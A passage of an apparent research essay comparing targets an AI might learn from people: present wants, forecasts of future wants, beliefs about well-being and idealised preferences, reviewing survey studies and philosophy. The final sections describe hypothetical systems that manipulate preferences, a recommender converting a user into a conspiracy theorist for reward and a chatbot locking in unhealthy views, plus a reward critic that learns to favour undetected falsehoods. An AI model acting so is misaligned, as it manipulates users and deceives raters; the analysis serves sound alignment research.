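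Retest agreement is only a rough ceiling on how accurately a machine can predict someone's answers. In this example, a machine that always predicted the man's usual answer would get 90 right, while the man himself matched only 82, because the machine would make no random slips of its own. The ceiling also depends on the time between surveys. If the man's views really change in that time, his retest agreement will fall, although a machine might predict his original answers just as well.

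*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used this benchmark to test simulations of 1,052 American adults. Each person spent about two hours talking to an AI interviewer about their life and opinions. They then took a personality test, played games for real money and answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. About two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

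The latest version of the study used Claude Opus 5.5 to play each participant. The researchers gave it different information about the person and asked it survey questions whose answers it hadn't seen. They also trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers to the same questions.

| Source of the prediction | Survey answers matched | As a share of retest agreement |
|---|---|---|
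| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| Claude with demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Claude with the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Claude with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| Qwen trained on other people's answers, with the same information | 75.2% | 95% |
| The participant two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

An earlier version of the study became known for an accuracy of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this figure was also a share of retest agreement, not the percentage of answers the simulations got right.

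Claude, given the interview and survey, closed about two-thirds of the gap between guessing the most common answer, which requires no knowledge of the individual, and the participants' own consistency. Most of the interview's benefit remained when the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, with accuracy falling only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

The interview and survey helped Claude predict what people would say about politics, religion or family, but not what they would do in games where they decided, for example, how much money to share with a stranger. Park and colleagues measured the average gap between predicted and actual choices in the games on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.27 when Claude had only demographic facts and 0.29 when it also had the interview and survey. Predicting the average choice for everybody gave 0.28, and participants' own choices differed by 0.21 between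 the two occasions.

These results are mainly about present attitudes. Park and colleagues retested people after two weeks because few of the attitudes should change in that time, so most of the 20% disagreement between people's first and second answers is probably noise. The simulations also had to match answers that people gave shortly after the interview. The methods ranked the same when scored against the second set of answers, but we can learn little from a two-week forecast about what anyone will want in ten years.

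### Projection bias

In *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003) review evidence that people usually know in which direction their tastes will change but underestimate by how much. They call this forecasting error *projection bias*. It differs from present bias, the extra weight people give to immediate rewards. Because of projection bias, a designer who asks people to predict their future wants will probably get answers too close to what they want now.

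In their formula, *u*(*c*, *s*) is the value a person gets from consuming *c* when she is in state *s*, such as being hungry. If she is now in state *s′*, she predicts that the value will be

$$\tilde u(c,s\mid s')=(1-\alpha)\,u(c,s)+\alpha\,u(c,s')$$

Her prediction is a weighted average of how she will feel and how she would feel now, with weight α on how she would feel now. If α is 0, she predicts correctly, and if α is 1, she expects her future tastes to be the same as her present ones.

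Loewenstein and colleagues illustrate the bias with an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, who asked office workers to choose a snack to receive in a week. The choices included apples, bananas, crisps and chocolate bars. Some workers chose just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when they were hungry. The snack would also arrive at one of these two times. The table gives the percentage who chose an unhealthy snack.

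| | Snack arrives when hungry | Snack arrives after lunch |
|---|---|---|
| Chose when hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Chose after lunch | 56% | 26% |

The workers allowed for their future hunger, since more of them chose an unhealthy snack when it would arrive late in the afternoon. But their present hunger also affected their choices, even though it would be irrelevant a week later. If we assume that people chose correctly when their present state matched their future one, 78% really want an unhealthy snack when hungry and 26% do after lunch. Of the hungry workers who expected to be full, 42% chose one, which is 31% of the way from the correct 26% to 78%. Those who had just eaten and expected to be hungry made a slightly larger error, 42% of the way from the correct 78% to 26%. These figures give only a rough idea of α, because the formula describes the value one person puts on a snack and the table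 gives percentages of a group.

Hunger is a useful test because adults have experienced it thousands of times and could have learned to allow for it. Similar errors occur with possessions. In one study that Loewenstein and colleagues cite, people said how much they would sell a coffee mug for if they owned it, then asked for significantly more once they received it. Noise may be an exception to the pattern because people get even the direction of the change wrong, expecting to get used to the noise but often becoming more irritated.

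A regular error is easier to correct than a random one. Suppose a worker who has just eaten would value a bag of crisps at 2 now and predicts that she will value it at 5 when she is hungry. If α is 0.4, a machine can solve the formula for her future value:

$$u(c,s)=\frac{5-0.4\times 2}{1-0.4}=7$$

To do this, the machine needs a value for α, and Loewenstein and colleagues warn that α probably differs between kinds of change. Someone may be much better at predicting how she will feel when thirsty than how she would feel if addicted to cocaine. A machine can estimate α for hunger by comparing forecasts with choices over a few weeks, but a person may face retirement or parenthood only once.

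### The end-of-history studies

Over longer periods, people may underestimate how much they will change. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some described how they had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how they would change over the next ten. The researchers compared, for example, the predictions of 30-year-olds with the memories of 40-year-olds, since both groups were describing the decade from 30 to 40.

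At every age, people predicted less change than those ten years older remembered. This was true of personality, values such as success and security, and preferences such as favourite food or type of holiday. Older people both reported and predicted less change than younger people did.

Another 170 people gave the most they would pay for a concert ticket. One group would pay an average of $129 now to see their current favourite band in ten years' time. The other would pay an average of $80 to see, within the next week, the band that was their favourite ten years ago. Quoidbach and colleagues conclude that people pay too much for future chances to enjoy what they like today, although the payments in this study were hypothetical.

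Jarrett (2013) objected in *"The end of history illusion" illusion* that the studies relied on people's memories of what they used to be like. The gap between prediction and memory would also appear if people predicted the future correctly but exaggerated how much they had changed in the past. A better study would ask people for predictions, wait ten years and then measure them again.

Quoidbach and colleagues tried to check whether people remember change accurately by using a separate survey that had measured the personalities of 3,808 American adults twice, about ten years apart. They compared measured, remembered and predicted change using a correlation that is 1 when nobody's scores change and falls as scores change more. It was 0.52 for measured change, 0.51 for remembered change and 0.65 for predicted change. People therefore seemed to remember how much they had changed accurately but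 to underestimate how much they would change.

The comparison is less secure because the two surveys gave different personality tests to different people. Even someone whose personality stayed exactly the same would also score a little differently ten years later, so the real change was smaller than 0.52. Such random differences had less effect on people who described their past and present selves in a single sitting. If the change they remembered was still as large as the measured change, they may have exaggerated how much they had changed, as Jarrett suspected.

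Quoidbach and colleagues also tested two other explanations for the gap between predicted and reported change. The first was that people who expect to change but don't know how might sensibly predict their present score on every trait. The researchers therefore asked 1,163 people simply how much they had changed "as a person" or how much they would, and the gap remained. The second was that people might misremember their past, so the researchers asked about easily remembered facts, such as who their best friend had been ten years earlier. People expected fewer such changes than those ten years older reported, and it seems unlikely that many people wrongly remember having had a different best friend. Together with the snack experiment, these results make it likely that people underestimate future change, but the size of the error over a decade remains uncertain.

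These biases can mislead a machine that learns from people's forecasts. If a man of 30 names his present tastes when someone asks what he will like at 40, the machine will learn a present want labeled as a future one. It could predict his forecasts very accurately for ten years without anyone noticing the mistake.

### Forecasting values from historical trends

Another approach is to learn how values have changed in the past and continue the trend. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProgressGym* to test this on the values of whole societies. They worried that AI systems trained on today's opinions would help preserve today's moral mistakes, as a machine that shared the common opinions of a slave-owning society might have helped preserve slavery.

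Since nobody can question people from the 13th century, the researchers trained versions of Meta's Llama 3 to stand in for people from each century from the 13th to the 21st. The training data was 38 gigabytes of books, laws and other texts, almost all in English. Another model then learned from the preferences of each stand-in in turn. In one task it had to match the values of the current century, and in another it scored better the closer it came to those of later centuries. The researchers compared values along 19 dimensions, using answers to several thousand moral questions. In a further task, which concerns systems that change what people want, the learning model also influences the stand-ins.

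The simplest method followed each century's preferences, while the alternatives extrapolated from them. For example, if people preferred an answer 40% of the time in one century and 50% in the next, a simple extrapolation would predict 60% in the century after. Qiu and colleagues tried a simpler and a more elaborate form of extrapolation, training the model for each with both reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses a reward model, and direct preference optimisation. The table shows the better result from two versions of each method at predicting later values. Higher scores are better.

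| Method | With a reward model | With direct preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Follow current values | 23.3 | 31.7 |
| Simpler extrapolation | 27.2 | 31.3 |
| More elaborate extrapolation | 29.5 | 30.1 |

Extrapolation helped when the researchers used a reward model, but following current values produced the highest score. Qiu and colleagues describe the results as exploratory, and they found that the stand-ins reflected historical changes in values only to a limited extent. One possible reason is that each began as a modern language model, already trained on a great deal of modern opinion before it was trained on any medieval text.

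The results give no clear reason to prefer extrapolation even for a society, and one person has a much shorter history. A machine might have records of a woman's opinions at 20, 30 and 40, but a trend through three points could easily be noise. Her future opinions may also depend on events that the trend doesn't reflect, such as an illness or a new job.

### Stable wants and better forecasters

Many future wants are easy to predict because they are the same as present ones. In Park and colleagues' study, people's answers matched those they had given two weeks earlier 79.5% of the time. Predicting that nobody's answers would change would therefore have been more accurate than every simulation in the study. A machine that has a person's answer to a question doesn't need an elaborate model to predict their answer two weeks later.

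People's earlier answers predict their later ones less well as more time passes. Park and colleagues compared how consistently their participants answered 131 survey questions two weeks apart with reliability estimates from earlier surveys that had returned to the same people every two years. Consistency was higher over two weeks for 108 of the questions. Personality scores in the survey that Quoidbach and colleagues used were far from fixed over ten years, but with a correlation of 0.52, a person's old score is still a useful guide to her new one.

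If 90 of a person's 100 wants stay the same for a year, a prediction that nothing will change is 90% accurate but misses all ten changes. Those ten are the cases in which serving her future wants would mean doing something different from serving her present ones, so a method may have high average accuracy and still fail to predict any change.

A machine can sometimes predict how a person's wants will change better than the person can. An office worker who chooses next week's afternoon snacks just after lunch underestimates how hungry she will be at four o'clock. A canteen's ordering system that has recorded what she buys at four o'clock every day can avoid this mistake, because its prediction doesn't depend on whether she is hungry now.

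When a person has never experienced a change, a machine can use reports from people who have. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a study in which healthy people predicted that life on long-term kidney dialysis would rate 0.39, on a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health. Dialysis patients rated it 0.56. The gap grew when other researchers made such scales more precise, which suggests that patients weren't simply using the scale differently. In another study, people waiting for a kidney transplant predicted their quality of life a year ahead. Those who got a transplant had a lower quality of life than they had predicted, and those who didn't had a higher one.

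A machine with access to thousands of patients' reports could therefore give a woman with failing kidneys a more realistic forecast than she could imagine herself. Patients would still differ widely from the average, and how a patient rates life on dialysis is not quite the same as what she wants. To test the machine's advantage directly, researchers would need to collect forecasts from both the patient and the machine before treatment began, then ask the patient the same questions a year later.

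## Studies comparing what people choose with what they think is good for them

A machine can learn what a person thinks is good for her by asking. A viewer who stays up for another episode can say the next day that she needs more sleep, and the machine can record her answer without any data on what she watches. A language model may not even need to ask, because it has learned from memoirs, advice columns and obituaries in which people describe what makes a life go well. People's beliefs about what is good for them therefore seem to be a counterexample to the claim that present wants are the easiest to learn.

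What a viewer thinks is good for her is in some senses easy to learn, but it settles very little. Statements about what is good for people are plentiful, although few come from the viewer herself, and her own opinion is quick to check and likely to last. If she says "I need more sleep", a machine still doesn't know how much television she thinks an hour of sleep is worth, or whether the last episode of a series is an exception. She may also say that time with her sister matters more than anything. If the two of them are watching together at 11 pm, a machine that knows both beliefs still has to weigh them against each other.

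A person's answer about her well-being also depends on the question. In *What Do Happiness Data Mean?*, Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues (2021) point out that researchers make different assumptions about what such answers measure. She might be judging the present or her whole lifetime, and her own good or her family's. A machine that makes the wrong assumption can record her answer exactly and still misinterpret what she believes.

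### Which job to take and which would make you happier

In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) asked people to imagine choosing between two jobs. One paid $80,000 a year and left time for about 7.5 hours of sleep a night. The other paid $140,000 but had unusual hours and left time for only about 6. People said which job they thought they would choose and which they thought would give them a happier life.

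The researchers used 13 choices of this kind in 29 versions of the survey. They surveyed 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 633 students at Cornell University and a representative sample of 1,000 American adults. The national sample answered only the question about the jobs. In 83% of cases, on average, people said they would choose the option they expected to make them happier.

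In the Denver survey, 12% of people expected to be happier with more sleep but chose the higher salary, and only 1% did the reverse. In all seven choices that set money against something else, such as time, friends or a visit to family, more people favoured the money when they said what they would choose than when they said what would make them happier.

The table shows how often students' two answers conflicted. It leaves out students who expected no difference in happiness.

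| First option or second option | Chose the first, expected to be happier with the second | Chose the second, expected to be happier with the first |
|---|---|---|
| Apple or orange | 2% | 3% |
| More sleep or more income | 1% | 23% |
| Socialising or sleep | 17% | 6% |
| Family visit or money | 5% | 12% |
| Selective college or sociable college | 22% | 3% |
| Interesting work or practical career | 3% | 35% |

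The researchers included the apple and the orange to test their method. They expected the two answers to match when the choice affected little besides enjoyment, and they did about 95% of the time. The answers differed much more for decisions that students regarded as important in their own lives. A machine that learned what someone would choose would therefore usually also have learned what she thought would make her happier if the choice was a snack or a small purchase, but often not if it was a career.

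The choice between socialising and sleep most resembles the viewer's choice in the evening. About one student in six would have gone out even though they expected sleep to make them happier. But most students expected going out to make them happier, so a machine that assumed everyone thought an early night would be better for their happiness would have been wrong about the majority.

### Reasons other than happiness

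Someone who chooses the career she expects to make her less happy may be acting against her own judgement, or she may think a good life involves more than happiness. To find out which, the researchers asked the students to compare the options on eleven other aspects of life, including health, family happiness, control over their lives and sense of purpose.

Expected happiness was by far the best single predictor of what students would choose. It accounted for 38% of the variation in their choices, compared with 21% for the other eleven aspects together and 41% for all twelve. After happiness, the aspects that added most were a sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status. For the choice between interesting work and a practical career, happiness alone accounted for only 24%, and adding the other aspects raised this to 37%.

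The students mostly stood by their choices. Only 7% said that any conflict between their two answers was a mistake, although 23% thought they would regret it. Many said they had weighed their own happiness against their family's, or short-lived happiness against a long-term goal. A student who picks the practical career to support her parents may believe that this is the better life for her. If so, a machine that flagged her choice as a mistake because the other career would make her happier would be wrong about what she thinks is good for her.

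Another question came closer to measuring what people think is good for them. In Denver and in some of the student surveys, people also said which option they would *want themselves* to choose. In 28% of cases, this differed from the option they thought they would choose. Some of these people were probably predicting a failure of self-control. But when Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues replaced the predicted choice with the choice people wanted to make, aspects such as purpose still helped to explain the answers. Failures of self-control therefore can't be the only reason people choose something other than what they think would make them happiest.

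The wording of the question affected the results here too. Among the Denver patients, the choice conflicted with the answer about well-being 11% of the time when the question was about satisfaction with life, and 17% of the time when it was about happiness. Asking the same people both what they would choose and what would make them happier may also have exaggerated the differences. The average gap between the two sets of answers was 10.8 percentage points when the same people answered both questions, and 7.4 when different people answered each.

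The study has a more basic limitation for comparing present wants with beliefs about one's own good, because nobody actually took a job or lost any sleep. Both answers were predictions that people made in a calm moment. The viewer might say in a survey that she would go to bed and that this would make her happier, then press play that night. Her survey answers would agree with each other, but her behaviour would contradict both. Real choices may therefore differ from beliefs more often than the study's 17% average, though the study can't show by how much.

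### Putting weights on 126 parts of a life

General beliefs are more useful to a machine if it also knows how people trade one good thing against another. In *What Do People Want?*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025) tried to measure these trade-offs for 126 aspects of well-being, from family happiness and financial security to having one's traditions honoured. The paper's first version describes more than a million choices by 3,358 people recruited online. Its main estimates use 574,282 choices by the 896 people who got far enough through the survey to cover every aspect.

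Each person first rated her current level of an aspect, such as her physical health, from 0 to 100. She then chose between small changes from the levels she had reported, for example four more points of health or six more points of social status. The researchers assumed that, apart from random error, she chose aspect *A* over aspect *B* when

$$M_A\,\Delta_A > M_B\,\Delta_B$$

where Δ is the number of points gained and *M* is the value of one more point. If someone prefers two points of health to eight points of status, a point of health must be worth more than four times as much to her. Over many such choices with different numbers of points, the method narrows down the ratio.

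People put the most weight on family, health and money. Parents valued one more point of "your children's health" 67 times as much as one more point of the average aspect. A point of satisfaction with life was worth only about twice the average. A machine that treated a person's rating of her life as a complete summary of what is good for her would miss much of what these people said they would choose.

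However, such comparisons are difficult. A parent has to imagine her children's health improving while her own satisfaction stays the same, although in real life the two would probably rise together. The researchers acknowledge that people may not fully imagine some of the changes.

To check their estimates, they measured each aspect again in units of how widely people's ratings varied, since a "point" might mean different things for different aspects. The order of the aspects hardly changed (rank correlation 0.992). They also asked people to rate the aspects directly. The estimates correlated at 0.84 with ratings of how important each aspect was, 0.87 with ratings of how valuable a little more would be, and 0.93 with ratings of how much people would give up to get more. The match was closest when the question most resembled the choices, which suggests that importance and willingness to trade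 are related but separate beliefs.

People might also have given answers that made them look good. To test this, the researchers asked whether someone would play down wanting each aspect because admitting it might look bad. These ratings explained about 15% of the variation in the estimates, and correcting for them left the order largely the same. Feeling generous and doing one's duty ranked 107th and 103rd out of 126, which would be odd if people had mainly been trying to seem virtuous. In a later version, Benjamin and colleagues give a range of estimates, from one with no correction to one that probably corrects too much.

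All these checks compare answers with other answers, so they don't show whether the 896 people live by the weights they reported. The researchers call for tests with real choices. They also expect only small differences, in their surveys, between what people prefer and what people think is good for them. That may be reasonable when someone is calmly comparing points of health and status, but the viewer at 11 pm prefers something different from what they think is good for them.

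The study also found that people's weights varied widely within every demographic group, but much less between groups. Men and women agreed on nearly everything, and income made no systematic difference. A machine therefore can't learn much about one woman's priorities from her age, sex and salary. Her priorities may also change. For many aspects, people who had less of the aspect valued another point of it more highly. If the same is true of one person over time, a woman could believe all her life that health matters, but give it much more weight after an illness.

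### What a language model knows about good lives

People's statements and behaviour often suggest different priorities. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, give the examples of someone who says relationships matter more than income but takes the better-paid job, and someone who thinks life is priceless but doesn't fasten a seatbelt. They argue that neither statements nor behaviour is automatically more reliable. For instance, economists often estimate the value of a longer life from the extra pay in dangerous jobs, but people who accept such jobs may not be typical, and most people judge small changes in risk badly.

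They instead let people choose between whole lives. They wrote 28 stories, each describing a person's work, family, friendships, income and death in a few paragraphs, and varied details such as income and age at death. They then showed Americans pairs of stories and asked, "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" The main analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 people. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered the same questions before the human results were public, so it couldn't have learned those results from published work.

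Two people who saw the same pair of stories chose the same life about 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a randomly chosen person more often, about 66% of the time when it answered immediately and about 68% when it reasoned first.

Part of the explanation is that people are inconsistent. When they saw the same pair again four weeks later, they chose the same life only 74% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.49. Abdel Haq and colleagues assumed that people answer at random in a fraction *q* of cases and otherwise follow a fixed preference. The correlation between a person's two answers is then (1 − *q*)², because both answers have to reflect the preference, and solving for *q* gives

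$$q = 1-\sqrt{0.49} = 0.30$$

By this estimate, people choose as if at random about 30% of the time. GPT-5.4 did so 9% of the time without reasoning and 6% with it. After allowing for this randomness, the researchers estimated that about 80% of people really preferred the same life in an average pair, and that GPT-5.4 picked the majority's choice in 86% of pairs without reasoning and 92% with it. The last two figures are quite uncertain, with standard errors of about 12 percentage points.

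The model's answers also seemed to roughly match how people trade one good thing for another. When it answered immediately, the income it would give up for a longer life or less hardship at work was within 50% of what people would give up. That is still a wide margin. If people would give up $10,000 a year on average for some benefit, the model's figure could be anywhere from $5,000 to $15,000.

Reasoning made GPT-5.4 slightly better at predicting which life a person would choose, but worse at estimating these trade-offs. With reasoning, its values for longevity and hardship differed from people's by 50% to 150%. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that reasoning may help a model pick out the most striking features of a story but not help it weigh things that are always present, such as income and length of life.

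GPT-5.4's predictions did not improve meaningfully when the researchers gave it each person's age, sex, marital status and number of children, or when they added answers to eight questions about attitudes to matters such as money, work, risk and longevity. Richer information might have helped, since a two-hour interview considerably improved predictions of people's survey answers in the study by Park and colleagues. But the language model's initial advantage seems to come mainly from knowledge about people in general. Without any information about the viewer, it could predict that she probably thinks sleep is good for her, but not how much she would give up to get it.

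Even the model's general knowledge may include mistakes that many people share. Abdel Haq and colleagues say they can't yet tell whether the model has learned people's preferences about lives or copied biases that look like preferences. If most people overestimate how much a large house would improve their lives, a model could match their answers perfectly and repeat the error to every user who asked for advice.

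### What people would want if they knew more

A person can accurately and sincerely report what she thinks is good for her, hold that belief steadily, and still be wrong. For example, the surveys of dialysis patients showed that healthy people's predictions about life on dialysis were too gloomy. If neither a person's choices nor her beliefs establish what is good for her, a designer who wants to promote her good needs some other account of it.

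In an influential 1986 account, the philosopher Peter Railton argued that what is good for a person is what she would want herself to want if she had full and vivid knowledge of herself and her circumstances and made no errors in reasoning. He describes a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and wants milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want him to have clear liquids instead, and Railton thinks the reason lies in ordinary facts about his body. Yudkowsky's Fred, who asks for the box without the diamond, is in a similar position.

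Railton asked what a fully informed Lonnie would want for himself if he were about to be in the ordinary Lonnie's place. A fully informed person wouldn't need a guidebook, but he could still want his uninformed self to carry one. Railton also thought that people can learn their interests through experience. If Lonnie happens to drink clear liquids and feels better, he may come to want them without learning about dehydration. A machine could use such evidence by recording what people come to want after they have tried both options.

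David Sobel objected in 1994 that full information may be impossible for a single mind to use. To compare two lives fairly, the informed adviser would have to know what living each one is like. But part of the value of life in an isolated religious community might depend on never having known the alternatives, and nobody can fully appreciate that innocence while remembering life in a city. Sobel doubted that an adviser who lived each life, forgot it, and recalled them all at the end would have one settled standpoint from which to rank them. She might also find any ordinary life too limited to be worth living.

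A defender can answer that most decisions need much less information. One fact about dehydration is enough to correct Lonnie's wish for milk, and a few facts about sleep might correct the viewer's belief. If we ask what the adviser would want if she were about to become the ordinary person, she also has a reason to care about that person's life. These replies work best for small corrections. When someone is choosing between becoming a nun and starting a family, the relevant information may include the experiences that Sobel thought no one could combine.

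Connie Rosati's 1995 objection concerns authority. What a person cares about depends partly on her character, and learning everything about every possible life would probably change that character. A shy woman who had vividly experienced a hundred lives on stage might no longer be shy, and might advise her actual self to pursue a career in the theatre. Rosati asked why the actual woman should accept advice from someone who no longer cares about what matters to her.

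Rosati herself developed one answer, which is to idealise people only in ways they would accept. The shy woman might agree that her opinion would be more trustworthy after a good night's sleep and a conversation with an actor, but not after a change of personality. This makes the account more modest and gives a machine more to learn, because it must find out both what she believes is good for her and which changes to herself she would trust to improve that belief. Wei Dai made the same point about short-term preferences on reflection, so the requirement also affects that form of the narrow target.

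### The economists' dispute over which choices to respect

Economists have usually avoided these questions by treating people's choices as the measure of their welfare, while many psychologists use how people feel about their lives. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues explain that the two groups interpret conflicts between choice and expected happiness in opposite ways. If a student chooses a practical career but expects to be happier with interesting work, an economist may conclude that her welfare includes more than happiness. The psychologist Christopher Hsee and his colleagues would suspect a mistake, because they think people choosing between options give too much weight to things that seem rational or are easy to count, such as money, and too little to how they will feel.

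Economists can reply by citing the evidence about purpose and family happiness, since a person can sensibly accept less happiness for the sake of either. Hsee's explanation still fits some cases. A man who takes a job for the salary but can't name anything he will do with the money seems more likely to be making a mistake. Even economists sometimes trust what people say over what they choose, for example when temptation, social pressure or bargaining within a family may have distorted the choice.

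In 2009, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a compromise that keeps choice as the standard but lets an analyst set aside choices people made while misunderstanding their options. Among the remaining choices, one option counts as better than another only if the person never picks the second when the first is available. An analyst would set aside Lonnie's choice of milk because he was wrong about what it would do. The viewer's choices are harder to deal with because she understands both options each time, yet picks sleep when she decides at 6 pm and the episode when she decides at 11 pm. Unless the analyst has a reason to discard one of these choices, neither option counts as better for her.

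Bernheim and Rangel accept that their method will sometimes give no answer. But a streaming service has to do something when an episode ends, and starting the next one by default already favours the viewer's 11 pm choice. Some recommendation systems have tried ranking items by what users say they want instead of what they click on, which in effect gives more weight to a calmer judgement.

Robert Sugden, another economist, objects to the search for corrected preferences. With Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux, he argued in 2016 that economists who try to remove errors from people's choices often picture a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Psychology gives little reason to believe such an agent exists. If the viewer chooses one thing at 6 pm and another at 11 pm, there may be no hidden preference behind either choice. Sugden would judge an arrangement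 by the opportunities it gives people, whatever they choose.

Bernheim and Rangel can answer that their method needs only evidence that somebody misunderstood her options, not an inner agent. Opportunity is also an awkward standard for people who want to limit their own choices. The sophisticated planner who leaves her tablet in another room gives up an opportunity on purpose, and she might pay for software that locked it at 11 pm. Sugden doubts that people want such limits as often as many behavioural economists suppose. A service could find out how many of its customers want them by offering the lock in the afternoon, but it would still have to decide what to do when a customer asked at 11 pm to remove it.

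## Formal models and simulations of a system that acts on each target

A streaming service's software may learn mostly from evenings when the viewer has nothing to lose by watching. On a Saturday at 8 pm with an hour free, she wants an episode, will be glad on Sunday that she watched it, and thinks an evening off is good for her. Software with any of these as its target would play the episode. Systems with different targets would act differently only in situations that the training didn't include.

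| Situation | Present want | Future want | Belief about her own good | Goals inferred with a model of her errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: Saturday, 8 pm, an hour free | Play | Play | Play | Play |
| Training: Saturday, 8 pm, the series has turned dull | Offer something else | Offer something else | Offer something else | Offer something else |
| New: Tuesday, 11 pm, a cliffhanger | Play | Stop | Stop | Stop |
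| New: Tuesday, 11 pm, the final episode, which she planned at dinner to watch | Play | Play | Stop | Play |
| New: a month of late nights would make her content with less sleep | Play tonight | Start the month | Stop | Stop |

The last column shows what the software would do if it inferred her goals using a model of rational behaviour, which here treats overrunning her dinnertime plan as an error. "Future want" means her wish the next morning, or after the month in the last row.

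Suppose an engineer thinks it 40% likely that the software has learned the viewer's present wants and 20% likely that it has learned each of the alternatives. He tests it on a thousand Saturday evenings, and it plays the episode every time. To apply Bayes' rule, he multiplies each probability by the chance of seeing those results if the software had learned that target. The chance is the same for every target, so the probabilities stay at 40% and 20%. He would learn more from testing it on one Tuesday with a cliffhanger, but he has to think of trying that. Some situations are also too dangerous to try. *What Values May an AI Learn?* mainly concerns machines that could seize power, and nobody can safely test how a machine behaves once it has that option.

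### What simplicity adds

When several targets fit the data equally well, the result depends on which one training tends to find. According to *What Values May an AI Learn?*, training favours whatever predicts reward best and, among equally good predictors, whichever is simplest for a neural network to learn. So the critic in the essay's simplified chatbot would probably favour text that the user will like as it stands. Early in training, the critic might check little more than whether the user is likely to say "great" or "amazing". Later it can learn more complicated patterns, including the raters' predictable mistakes.

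Suppose the critic has begun to give honest replies higher scores. Whenever a falsehood from the chatbot goes undetected, it gets a higher rating than the critic predicted, so training reduces the extra score the critic gives to honesty.

The essay borrows an example from Yudkowsky to show why designers may expect a different result. Some biologists once believed that predators would evolve to limit their own breeding for the good of the group. Michael Wade later tested this kind of selection by repeatedly choosing the insect populations with the lowest numbers. The insects evolved to eat eggs and larvae instead of restraining their breeding, because Wade's selection favored low numbers however they came about.

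This argument favours present wants less than it seems to, because it implies that the critic will learn to predict the rating no matter when the rater gives it. If the service collected its ratings at 7 am, the critic would learn to predict the viewer's approval at 7 am. If the service asked her what she thought was good for her, the critic would learn to predict her beliefs about that. The advantage of present wants therefore comes partly from designers' habit of collecting ratings immediately.

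Readers of the essay disagreed about how much a critic can learn. One commented that reward is a single number, which leaves much less room for rich concepts than an image does. Another replied that those numbers can add up to a lot of information over a training run, and that developers have begun to reward answers by criteria other than which one people prefer. A developer could include "would she still approve tomorrow?" among the criteria, though the result would be only as good as the judgement of the model applying it. The essay describes its analysis of honesty as tentative, and it does not measure how simple any of these targets is for a real network.

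### Wants that the system can change

In the last row of the table, the software's own actions change what the viewer wants. Großmann calls this *performative target shift*, meaning that a system's behaviour alters the preferences by which people will later judge it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a mathematical model of the problem. It has five parts:

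$$M=\langle S,\Theta,A,T,R_\theta\rangle$$

*S* is the set of situations, and *A* is the set of actions the system can take. Θ is the set of states of mind the person can have, including her preferences, beliefs and moods. Each state of mind θ has its own reward function. *T* gives the probability that an action in one situation and state of mind will lead to another situation and state of mind. An ordinary model of this kind has a single reward function, so its scores can't show that a person has changed her mind about an action.

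In one of their examples, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. If a recommendation system shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. If it then stops showing them, he goes back to his natural state. His rewards for each step are as follows.

| | The system leaves Bob alone | The system shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

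Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and the system acts three times. Designers could score the result by what Bob wants at the start, at each moment, or at the end.

| Whose wants count | Leave him alone three times | Show him conspiracy theories three times | Best for the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob at the start | 30 | −300 | Leave him alone |
| Bob at each moment | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Convert him |
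| Bob at the end | 30 | 300 | Convert him |

Scoring by each moment seems fair, because the person living through a moment is the one who judges it. But it makes the conversion an investment, with a loss of 100 at the first step and a gain of 100 at every later step. Over *H* steps, converting Bob is worth it when

$$-100+100(H-1)>10H$$

which is true from three steps onwards. Scoring by the end is worse for the natural Bob, since his objection then counts for nothing. Even if the system acted only once, it would convert him, because the Bob it produced would score the conversion at 100, and an untouched Bob would score being left alone at 10.

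Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person who can change once and can't change back. If her long-run average reward is higher after the change than it could be without it, a system that adds up her wants moment by moment and plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

### Serving the wants a person starts with

Fixing the target at the start protects Bob only because he starts in his natural state. If the system first meets him as a conspiracy theorist, three more doses score 300 and leaving him alone scores −300. If he recovered by chance, the system would convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this *lock-in*. In another of their examples, a therapy chatbot learns what its user Charlie values while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and it keeps encouraging those patterns when he might otherwise have come to question them. Retraining the chatbot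 from time to time might not help, because a person whose views it has kept in place may express the same views again.

A system that serves a person's starting wants may also change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes one. He then hates the life, scoring it at −10 for every step, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it still serves the wants he had before he tried it.

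The same approach can block a change that someone would welcome. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer could nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she scores nudges at 100, even for the times when she is tired. Her scores are the same as Bob's. A trainer that serves her starting wants leaves her alone, while one that serves her later wants nudges her. Many people would approve of influencing Diana and object to influencing Bob, but Carroll and colleagues point out that no rule based only on the numbers can treat the two differently. The model omits the facts that distinguish them, such as whether the theories Bob comes to believe are true.

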